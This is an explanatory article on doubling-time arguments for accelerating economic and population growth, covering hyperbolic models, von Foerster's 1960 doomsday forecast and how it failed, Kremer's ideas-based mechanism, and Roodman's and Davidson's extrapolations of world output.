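# Doubling-time arguments for accelerating growth

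## What a doubling time is and what the argument claims

A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double at a given growth rate, the percentage by which it increases in a year. Historians, economists and engineers have worked out doubling times for the human population, world economic output, scientific papers, computing power and many other things. Some of these quantities have doubled faster as they grew. The world economy produced twice as much in 2019 as in 2000, while its earliest doublings must have taken millennia, as the economist David Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. From records like this one, some people conclude that growth will speed up again, perhaps as much as it did in the industrial revolution. Some of them also conclude that the speed-up will continue the existing trend rather than break suddenly from it.

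Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 70/3, or 23 years. At 30% a year the rule gives 2.3 years, but the exact answer is 2.6, because the rule slightly underestimates doubling times at high growth rates. If two economies both start at 100, then after 23 years the one growing at 3% reaches 197 and the one growing at 30% exceeds 41,000.

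The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses the term explosive growth for a rate ten times as high, with gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year) growing by 30% a year or more. As an example of the pace, he notes that Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use the same 30% threshold. The definition depends only on the growth rate, so a world economy that settled at a steady 30% would count as explosive even if it never accelerated again.

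### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth the growth rate stays constant. With y for the quantity, t for time and s for the growth rate, the equation is

dy/dt = s·y

and every doubling takes as long as the one before. People often say "exponential" of anything that grows alarmingly fast, which causes trouble here, because an exponential series shows growth but no acceleration in the sense that the argument needs. The yearly additions do get bigger, and on ordinary graph paper the curve bends upwards. On a scale that spaces 1, 10 and 100 equally, it is a straight line. Output per person in the United States has behaved roughly like this, growing by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820 according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. That is a doubling every 41 years or so, and almost a thirtyfold increase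 in two centuries. Nobody could infer from the steadiness of that series that the next doubling will take less than 41 years.

Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K:

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K)

The growth rate is now k·(1 − y/K). While y is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so a logistic curve looks exponential early on. At 1% of the ceiling the quantity still grows at 99% of its full rate k, at 10% it grows at 90% of that rate, and at 50% it grows at half of it. Suppose the quantity would double every 16 years if it had no ceiling. Starting from 1% of the ceiling, its first three doublings take 16.2, 16.5 and 17.0 years, and the difference is hard to see if measurements are off by a few per cent. The sixth doubling, from 32% to 64% of the ceiling, takes almost 31 years, and a seventh can't happen because it would take the quantity past the ceiling.

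Hyperbolic growth goes the other way, and the growth rate rises with size:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B greater than zero

This is the equation that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied to world population in 1960. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B. If B is 1, a quantity that has become twice as large also grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The solution, in the form that Roodman gives it (with T for his date of infinity), is

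y = (s·B·(T − t))^(−1/B)

T is the finite-time singularity, the date at which the formula reaches infinity. To see what happens to the doublings, turn the solution round so that it gives the time left before T:

T − t = 1/(s·B·y^B)

When y doubles, the right-hand side is multiplied by 2^(−B), so the remaining time shrinks to that fraction of what it was. The doubling therefore takes up a share 1 − 2^(−B) of the time that remained when it began. The next doubling takes up the same share of the time that is left, so it takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last one.

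With B = 1, both fractions are a half. From 32 years before the singularity, successive doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. After these 31 years the quantity is 32 times its starting size, and mathematically it doubles infinitely many more times in the one year left.

| Curve | Growth rate as the quantity grows | Five successive doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 |
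| Logistic, starting at 1% of its ceiling | falls, slowly at first | 16.2, 16.5, 17.0, 18.1, 20.9 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | rises in proportion to size | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 |

In the hyperbolic case, a doubling takes less time than the growth rate at its start would suggest. The growth rate at the start of the 16-year doubling is 1/32, or about 3% a year, which gives a doubling time of 22 years by the rule of 70. The doubling takes only 16 years because the rate rises during that time. Lists of historical doublings give the years that actually passed, whereas a doubling time calculated from this year's growth rate is based on the rate staying constant. Both figures shrink by the same factor from one doubling to the next, so either can show the pattern, but mixing them in one list can confuse comparisons.

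The singularity is a feature of the formula, not an event in the world. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works with such models expects the real quantity to become infinite. They expect the formula to fit for a while and then fail, much as an exponential fits the lower part of a logistic curve. It is hard to estimate how long the fit will last, and the formula can't be used to do so. A plain logistic curve cannot produce shortening doublings, because its growth rate always falls. A record of shortening doublings is therefore evidence against a logistic curve over that period, but not against a ceiling further up. Nor does it establish a hyperbola, because some other curves, such as double-exponential growth, have ever shorter doublings but never reach a singularity.

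Ord adds a practical reason why real growth should not reach infinity by a fixed date. Each round of self-reinforcing growth takes some time, which he calls the generation time, because people have to be born and machines have to be built. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, the quantity can still grow faster than any exponential, with doubling times approaching zero, but it remains finite at every date.

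### The argument in steps

In his blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the case by listing how long world output has taken to double since the year 0. He uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong that exclude the extra value of new kinds of goods. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the latest had already lasted more than 20 when he wrote. He grants that growth had been slowing for forty years, but still thinks that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing", with doublings that take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years. He had little idea whether such a run would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

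The doubling times in his list fall from 1,000 years to 15 in seven steps, so each doubling took, on average, 55% as long as the one before. A hyperbola with B of about 0.87 would give the same ratio. The individual steps vary widely, with one cutting the time to a third and another not cutting it at all, and after 1975 the times lengthen.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes the same observation with growth rates. In the long-run series he uses, GWP growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a naive extrapolation would put the third, to 30%, within a few decades.

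Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Over the long run, the doublings of some broad quantity, such as world output, have become shorter.
2. They shortened regularly enough for a single rule, in which growth rises with size, to describe most of the record.
3. That long record is a better guide to the coming decades than the recent past alone, because whatever made growth rise with size is still at work or will return.
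4. So the doublings will go on shortening. This is conclusion (a): growth will accelerate further.
5. Earlier accelerations came through a run of successively shorter doublings, and advances far ahead of an established trend are rare.
6. So the next acceleration will come the same way. This is conclusion (b): the change will follow the trend and not arrive as a sudden jump.

The argument for (a) depends mostly on step 3, which no amount of data about the past can settle. Christiano defends the step by arguing that projecting the last forty years of slow growth forward is also curve extrapolation, and that it feels like common sense only because we lived through those years. This seems right, but it only makes the two extrapolations comparable and does not show that the longer one is better. Davidson uses both series. For the near future he gives more weight to the recent, steady one, which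 is also better measured, and he shifts weight to the long, accelerating one as the forecast reaches further ahead.

Either conclusion can be true without the other. Growth could accelerate in a jump, which would make (a) true and (b) false. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) reads economic history as a handful of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant growth. On that reading, a new and much faster mode could take over without a long run of intermediate doublings. Conversely, a quantity that keeps doubling every 41 years follows its trend perfectly but does not accelerate.

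Conclusion (b) also needs a definition of a jump. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defines a jump, or "discontinuity", as an advance far larger than the earlier trend would have delivered in the same time. The group measures it in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also by AI Impacts, argues that jumps of more than about ten years are rare on measures that people care about. This claim is the main support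 for step 5.

The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against, as the group's own work on ships shows. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship made eleven jumps of ten years or more relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a suitable hyperbola. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. Someone who has already accepted a hyperbola to reach (a) can therefore reach (b) fairly easily, because almost any rise can fit a curve that steep.

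Christiano has proposed a test that does not require choosing a curve. As AI Impacts reports it, a takeoff (the period in which advanced AI goes from minor to overwhelming influence) is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The hyperbola with B = 1 passes because its four-year doubling ends before its one-year doubling begins. Any exact hyperbola passes if B is 2 or less. At B = 2, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last, so a four-year doubling is followed immediately by a one-year doubling. Above 2, the curve fails the test although it is smooth, so growth can stay on its trend without being slow. AI Impacts concedes something similar about AI systems that improve AI systems. If each step is only a little faster than the last, there is strictly no discontinuity, but once the steps come fast enough, people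 living through them might not notice the difference.

### The main kinds of objection

Some critics argue that estimates of ancient output are so uncertain that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, as Davidson allows. Others object to the choice of curve, since a hyperbola, a few joined exponentials and several other shapes can all pass near the same scattered points. A third group cites Roodman's finding that world growth since 1990 has been slower than his own accelerating model predicts from earlier history. Limits such as finite natural resources could flatten the curve or turn it downwards long before the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The causes of growth may also have changed. On Davidson's account, until about 1880 new ideas fed more people, who then had more ideas, but after that people in richer countries had fewer children even as they grew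 wealthier.

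## Population estimates over two thousand years and longer

World population provides the longest record of shortening doubling times. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 population estimates ranging from the time of Christ to 1958. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Few extrapolations of this kind can be checked against so many years of later data, so this one is a good test of whether a rule that fits a long record will keep holding afterwards.

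### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expected crowding to slow growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers follow something close to a logistic curve. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, and his colleagues suspected that people are different because they can communicate. People who communicate can form coalitions, and if everyone belongs to the same coalition, humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might protect its members better and improve their living conditions, so that births exceed deaths by a wider margin. They wrote this as

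a = a₀·N^(1/k)

where N is the population, a is its growth rate, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. This is the hyperbolic equation with 1/k in place of B. They called the hypothesis tentative, and they did not try to measure coalitions or their effects. The growth of cities and mass communication served only as illustrations.

The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

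where t is the year. They put the error on the date at 5.5 years either way, and the 24 points lay typically 7% from the curve. The value of k came out at 0.990, give or take 0.009, so B is almost exactly 1 and the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the population. The physicist Richard Fowler later built a theory on the same square law, which he set out in *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983). As for the exact day, 0.87 of the way through 2026 is about 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. With an error of 5.5 years nobody could have meant the day seriously.

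With B near 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its own general formula gives 0.50.) A doubling that began in 1960 would therefore end in late 1993, the next in 2010 and the one after that in 2018.

Von Foerster and colleagues also asked how early someone could have made the forecast. They calculated that, with the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne would have missed their date by up to 300 years, Elizabeth I by 110 and Napoleon by 30. Run backwards, the formula gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first single human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the assumption about communication must fail somewhere in the distant past. They were less explicit about where it might fail in the future, although Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not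 expect an infinite population. He was using the equation to argue for birth control. They recommended a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant by cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family.

### How the forecast turned out

*Science* printed several letters of objection in 1961. Some critics called the conclusions absurd, and others complained that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The second complaint can be checked against the formula, in which the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. That rate reaches 4% a year in 2002 and 14% in 2020. From the middle of 2025, the population would have to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The three researchers replied in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts'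 in Human Population Studies". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the reply alongside the letters.

The critics were right about the end of the curve, but its accuracy before then was a separate question. At first, the real population was higher than the formula predicted. A Reuters report that The Press printed as *Doomsday* (1966) put the world population at 3.375 billion, while the formula gives about 3.1 billion. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz wrote in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977) that the total was just passing 4 billion, compared with 3.7 billion on the curve. The table compares the formula with estimates from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*.

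| Year | 1960 formula, billions | UN estimate, billions | Real population relative to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |
| 2026 | 205 (on 1 January) | 8.3 | 96% below |

The mathematician James Serrin revisited the forecast in "Is Doomsday on Target?", published in *Science* in July 1975. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the figures above support his title. The equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) found that the population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the original article and its predicted doomsday.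 Press accounts say the population fell behind the formula in about 1993, while UN estimates put this between 1994 and 1995. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) counted 5.8 billion people in July 1997, when the formula gave 6.3 billion.

The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. It peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The population was then growing by a little over 2% a year, while the formula called for only 1.5%, so the population moved ahead of the formula's prediction. Then real growth slowed while the formula's growth rate kept rising, and the two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. The population stayed ahead of the prediction for another twenty years. So when Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, the acceleration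 had already ended, but this was not yet visible in the totals. Anyone who judges an accelerating trend by its level should expect a similar delay, because a total includes all past growth and changes slowly.

Falling birth rates ended the acceleration. Women had about four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, says the demographer Frank Swiaczny in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, and the world's birth rate is slightly less than half what it was in 1960. This drop in the birth rate is almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues had recommended, but it happened without a worldwide peoplo-stat. They had seen that birth rates would have to fall, but their equation did not allow for it.

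The United Nations now expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). These figures come from the UN's 2024 projections, which it still listed as its flagship report in September 2026. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. If the population peaks at 10.3 billion, its last doubling began around 1988 and will take almost a century, compared with about 37 years for the doubling before it.

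Some demographers and economists expect the peak sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility probably fell below the replacement level in 2026, and that on present trends the population will peak at about 9 billion by 2056 (reported in APN 2026). The two projections differ by 1.3 billion people and about thirty years, but the population does not double again from its present size in either.

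### Kremer's mechanism

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer replaced the vague idea of coalitions against nature with a model that makes each step explicit. The model starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from each of them.

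In the simplest version, output depends on technology A and population p, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^α, with α between zero and one

Because land is fixed, adding people to it lowers output per person, which is A·p^(α−1). Kremer then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that people multiply whenever output per person is above subsistence, until it has fallen back to that level. If ȳ is the subsistence level, the population that a given technology can support is

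p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

For example, if α is 2/3, the exponent is 3, and a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people at the same income per person.

The last equation is about ideas. Technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is the contribution of each person. Putting this into the previous equation gives

growth rate of population = g·p/(1−α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which again gives the hyperbola with B = 1. Kremer derived this from two separate links: more people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. Either link can fail while the other holds, and Kremer did not expect the second to last forever. In a fuller version of his model, population growth rises with income at first but falls once people become rich enough.

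To test the model, Kremer compared population growth with population size from one million BCE to 1990. He took his figures for the earliest periods from the biologist Edward Deevey, and most of the later ones from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Over most of that time, growth was faster when there were more people, despite setbacks such as the plague of the fourteenth century. The relationship broke down when growth began to slow in the 1960s. The data fit the model well, but they are weaker evidence than their million-year span might suggest, because there are only a few guesses for most of that period.

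### How much anyone knows about ancient populations

Historians can start from censuses for the Roman Empire and Han China. Chinese officials counted nearly 60 million people in 2 CE. The census of Augustus in 14 CE recorded almost 5 million Roman citizens, but historians disagree about whether that included women and children, so their estimates for Italy differ by a factor of two or more. Most of the world had no census, so researchers multiply the area that people occupied by a plausible density, which they take from the carrying capacity of the land, the sizes of excavated settlements or studies of modern hunter-gatherers. They may also count radiocarbon-dated sites, assuming that more people leave more remains, or use genetic diversity to infer how many ancestors a group had. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 range from about 8 million to more than 100 million.

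The United States Census Bureau has collected the main published estimates of world population. They run from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE, and from 170 to 400 million for the year 1. Pairing the lowest figure for one date with the highest for the other gives the range of growth rates these estimates allow.

| Period | Population at the start, millions | Population at the end, millions | Slowest growth, % a year | Fastest growth, % a year |
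|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1–10 | 5–20 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 5–20 | 170–400 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1–1500 | 170–400 | 425–540 | almost 0 | 0.08 |
| 1500–1800 | 425–540 | 813–1,125 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 1800–1900 | 813–1,125 | 1,550–1,762 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

Growth was faster after 1500 than before it on any choice of estimates, and it rose again after 1800 on all but the most extreme choice. The estimates for dates before 1500 are consistent with no acceleration. A population that started at 1.4 million in 10,000 BCE and grew by a constant 0.05% a year would have passed through the ranges for 5000 BCE, the year 1 and 1500. Growth may even have slowed after the year 1. Early growth was not necessarily steady, and the single estimates that exist for some dates in between fit a constant rate poorly. But the case for acceleration over those several thousand years depends on which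 estimates one chooses. Estimates of ancient world output share this uncertainty, since economists usually build them by multiplying population by a guess at output per person.

The 7% in the 1960 article is also less impressive because it measures how close the curve came to published guesses, and the error in those guesses is far larger. Von Foerster and colleagues took their points from encyclopaedias, almanacs, official yearbooks and scholarly surveys, and dropped estimates that they suspected of merely repeating others. For the year 1, their formula gives 95 million people, little more than half of the lowest estimate in the Census Bureau's collection. For 1500 it gives 360 million, also below the range of those estimates. The formula starts to agree with the modern figures only in the seventeenth century.

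### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer also used a test that needs no growth rates for the distant past. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges and separated groups of people who had broadly similar technology. Europe, Asia and Africa remained connected, while the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the Australian mainland, each became isolated. The larger regions presumably had more people from the start. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology and higher population densities by the time Europeans reached the isolated ones.

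Kremer gives population densities for about 1500 of 4.9 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. His range for Tasmania, 0.02 to 0.07, includes the Australian figure, although the Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

The order is roughly what the model predicts, and the Old World's first place is robust. Kremer used a low estimate of 14 million for the population of the Americas, but even 100 million would give only 2.6 people per square kilometre, well below the Old World. However, there are only five regions, and they differ in much more than size. Eurasia had wheat, rice, cattle and horses, while Australia had poor soils, little rain and hardly any plants or animals worth domesticating. People had also lived in the Americas for a much shorter time. A critic can explain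 the same ranking by geography alone. Still, comparing separate regions at one date avoids a problem with the long time series, in which population and technology both rose and would therefore correlate whatever the cause.

### A break around 1700

A more recent study supports a hyperbola over a much shorter period. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) plotted the inverse of the population, 1/N, against time from 10,000 BCE to 2023 CE. On this plot, a hyperbola with B = 1 is a straight line falling towards zero, and the singularity is the date at which the line would reach zero. Yakovenko found a good straight line only from about 1700 to 2000. It would reach zero in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960.

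Before that he finds two slower stages. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the population grew almost exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gently along a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1693 the curve changed, and the population began to grow about four times as fast at any given size as the earlier curve implied. The stages before 1500 depend on the uncertain figures discussed above, and many early points in such databases are interpolations, which any smooth curve fits easily. The evidence for the change around 1700 is stronger. That change counts against the claim that a single rule covers the whole record, because in Kremer's terms the constant g/(1−α) would have had to jump fourfold.

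Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. This correlation is consistent with his explanation, but it doesn't show whether fuel made the population grow or more people burned more fuel.

After 2000 the points for 1/N bend away from the line. To forecast future population, he adds a term that stops 1/N from reaching zero, a method physicists use for other curves, and gets a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. This forecast is questionable, partly because his formula makes the decline a mirror image of the rise, which birth and death rates don't require. The population is still growing by roughly 70 million a year. On his curve that growth would have to stop by 2030, and by about 2040 the population would be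 shrinking just as fast. The UN's estimate for 2026, 8.3 billion, is already above his maximum, although he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. He acknowledges that the peak could come a decade or two later than 2030.

The 1960 forecast's curve fit two millennia of published estimates to within 7%, but it was wrong within 35 years. Its stated error of 5.5 years reflected only the scatter of the points around the curve. No calculation from those 24 points could have covered the possibility that the rule would stop applying. Extending a hyperbola is also riskier than extending most curves, because the errors grow so quickly near the date when the curve becomes infinite. The formula's result was 12% too high in 2000 and more than three times the actual population in 2020.

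Only one of Kremer's two links clearly failed. The growth rate stopped rising because people who could feed more children chose to have fewer, so better technology no longer led to more births. The other link is that more people produce more ideas. Population figures since 1960 can't show whether it still holds, because they count people and not inventions. For growth to accelerate again by Kremer's route, something other than births would have to increase the supply of ideas, perhaps more researchers in a population of the same size, or machines that do research.

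## World output since prehistory: one accelerating curve or a few steps

Population stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but output can also grow because each person produces more. People who expect growth to speed up again therefore usually argue from world output rather than population. Their evidence is a reconstruction of output back to the Stone Age, to which economists have fitted two kinds of model. In one, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. In the other, growth stays at a nearly constant rate for very long periods, separated by two or three shifts to a much faster rate.

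### How to estimate the output of the ancient world

Much of the debate goes back to DeLong's (1998) *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, which calculates world output by multiplying population by average income. DeLong took the population figures from Kremer and the incomes since 1820 from Angus Maddison, an economic historian who reconstructed national accounts. He estimated earlier incomes by reasoning from Malthus. If populations grow only when people have more than they need to survive, then people in faster-growing populations must be better off.

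According to Roodman, DeLong turned this reasoning into numbers using data from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of annual population growth went along with $1,165 more income per person. DeLong applied the same ratio to earlier history, so his estimate of income per person is about $117 higher for a period in which the population grew by 0.1% a year than for one in which it did not grow. Roodman doubts that the ratio holds so far back, because it comes from the period when incomes were escaping the Malthusian limit.

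Maddison later published his own estimates for earlier dates, which can be used to check DeLong's. In Maddison's estimates, average income falls from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method gives a rise from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years, then only to $512 by 1500. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, written by an ancient historian, objects more broadly to economists' claim that income per person did not grow before 1800, and says that quite a lot of historical evidence contradicts DeLong's assumptions.

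DeLong also adjusted for new and better goods, whose value ordinary statistics partly miss. He added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000, which raises annual growth over that period by about 0.7 percentage points. Roodman leaves this adjustment out of his own series, noting that goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and that he has no way to say by how much.

Christiano's list of doublings, which shorten from 1,000 years to 15 and then lengthen, also comes from the version without the adjustment. In the discussion below *Hyperbolic growth*, he said he trusted that version more for comparisons with the distant past but didn't know how DeLong had produced the numbers. His argument depends on measuring time in doublings instead of years. Six of the eight doublings between the year 0 and 1975 came after 1570, so by this measure a period of rapid acceleration is not unusual.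 One reader replied that the recent slowdown is unusual by the same measure, because the economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell by almost half, and growth had nearly always sped up over earlier runs of three doublings.

Roodman built his series from Maddison's figures for the year 1 onwards. For 10,000 BCE he assumed 4 million people living at subsistence on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), which gives a world output of $1.6 billion. To fill the gaps before 1500 he assumed that income per person rose and fell in proportion to population. As a result, his average income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

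Nobody has a much better series. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate world growth over the long run, DeLong's and Maddison's. Both Maddison and Kremer drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for populations before 1500. The long-run chart in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* extends World Bank figures for 1990 backwards using Maddison's growth rates. When DeLong reposted his paper on Equitable Growth, he kept its warning that agreement among the population sources "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

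### One accelerating curve

Roodman has made the most careful attempt to fit a single curve to this history. His paper is dated June 2020, and he posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Its data end in 2019.

He starts from the hyperbola, in which the growth rate is s·Y^B, with Y for GWP. Then he adds a constant, δ, which is negative if the economy loses some of its productive capacity each year, as tools wear out and people forget techniques. Finally he adds a random shock at every instant:

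dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + shock

A shock in the model changes output, and output determines how fast the economy grows next, so one piece of luck can affect all later growth rather than just add scatter around a fixed curve. Roodman imagines a history in which someone invents the wheel a thousand years early and the breakthroughs snowball from there. Kremer's regressions, by contrast, do not properly account for how a shock in one decade affects growth over the following century.

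Because of the shocks, the model assigns probabilities to a range of possible outputs at each date. Its four unknowns are s, B, δ and the typical size of the shocks. Roodman looks for the values that make the whole series most probable, calculating the probability of each figure given the one before it. The preferred version uses 36 observations and gives the oldest about a third as much weight as the modern ones.

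The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Ignoring the small effect of δ, the growth rate rises by 46% (a factor of 2^0.55) when output doubles, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. This is a milder acceleration than in Christiano's list up to 1975, where each doubling took 55% as long as the last on average.

Roodman ran the fitted model forward 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE. Actual world output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations, but the timing of the take-off varies widely among them. In a sample of 20, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one simulation and had still not done so by 5000 CE in several others. When he started the model from actual output in 2019, half of the simulations reached infinity by 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the chance of never reaching it was about 10^−69.

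The model gives such a tiny probability because output by 2019 was so large that the kind of bad luck it allows for could hardly stop the acceleration. The calculation leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, which is far greater than 10^−69. But when Roodman fitted the model to a million years of data, it gave early humans a 98% chance of never taking off from the output of 1 million BCE. He says humanity may have been very lucky, or one set of constants may be unable to describe the periods before and after people had language.

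The date of infinity changes less than one might expect when the ancient figures change.

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with the oldest figures cut by 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
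| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

In the second and third rows, Roodman changed all the figures in the same direction, with smaller changes for more recent dates. This tests whether historians have systematically over- or underestimated ancient output, but not whether they have the shape of the path right, for example whether growth was flat for millennia and then jumped.

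The recent figures matter more. With data up to 2000, the model predicted infinite output in 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it predicted 2047, 28 years away, so the remaining time fell by only three years over those nineteen years.

Roodman also tested whether the industrial revolution fits the curve. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated later output. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and output was again above the 90th percentile. Three such high results in a row would be very unlikely if the shocks were independent. The percentiles since 1990 are all low. A single rule with random shocks therefore describes the overall rise, but not the speed of growth in the nineteenth century or its steadiness in recent decades.

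### What Roodman and Davidson make of the date

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He calls his model the best statistical representation he has seen of world economic history, though he jokes that this is worth little. He takes the infinity as a warning that the model omits something that becomes important as growth speeds up. For example, new technology takes time to spread, but in the model every improvement raises output everywhere at once. The model also holds fixed how people invest and consume, which would change if growth became that fast.

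Roodman also ran a more detailed simulation, with separate stocks of people, capital, skills and technology, in which production used up natural resources that nature replenished slowly. Output took off as before, but the boom soon exhausted the resources and output collapsed to almost nothing. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since people could switch to cleaner energy or protect what they depend on. But the simulation shows that an accelerating model can fit the past without predicting endless growth. He concludes that the long record points to instability more than to any particular date. Growth might explode, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause, or the economy might collapse.

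Davidson worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and came to trust the extrapolation less as he studied it. His simplest objection is that it starts from too high a growth rate, because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy without using recent growth rates. Output in 2020 was so large that the model's median growth rate for that year was 7%. Actual growth had averaged about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades, and about 2% in the richest economies.

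The size of this effect follows from the hyperbola, in which the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. With B at 0.55 and growth at 7%, that is 26 years from 2020, or 2046, almost exactly Roodman's date. At 3.5% growth it is 52 years, and at 2% it is 91. Davidson did the adjustment more carefully and asked when growth would first reach 30% a year. Roodman's model gives a median of 2043. When Davidson started it from 3.5% growth, the date moved to about 2075, and from 2%, to 2110 or later. Starting from these observed growth rates therefore delays the forecast by three decades or more, though Davidson does not claim that the adjusted versions are better forecasts, because growth in the last few decades may have been unusually slow.

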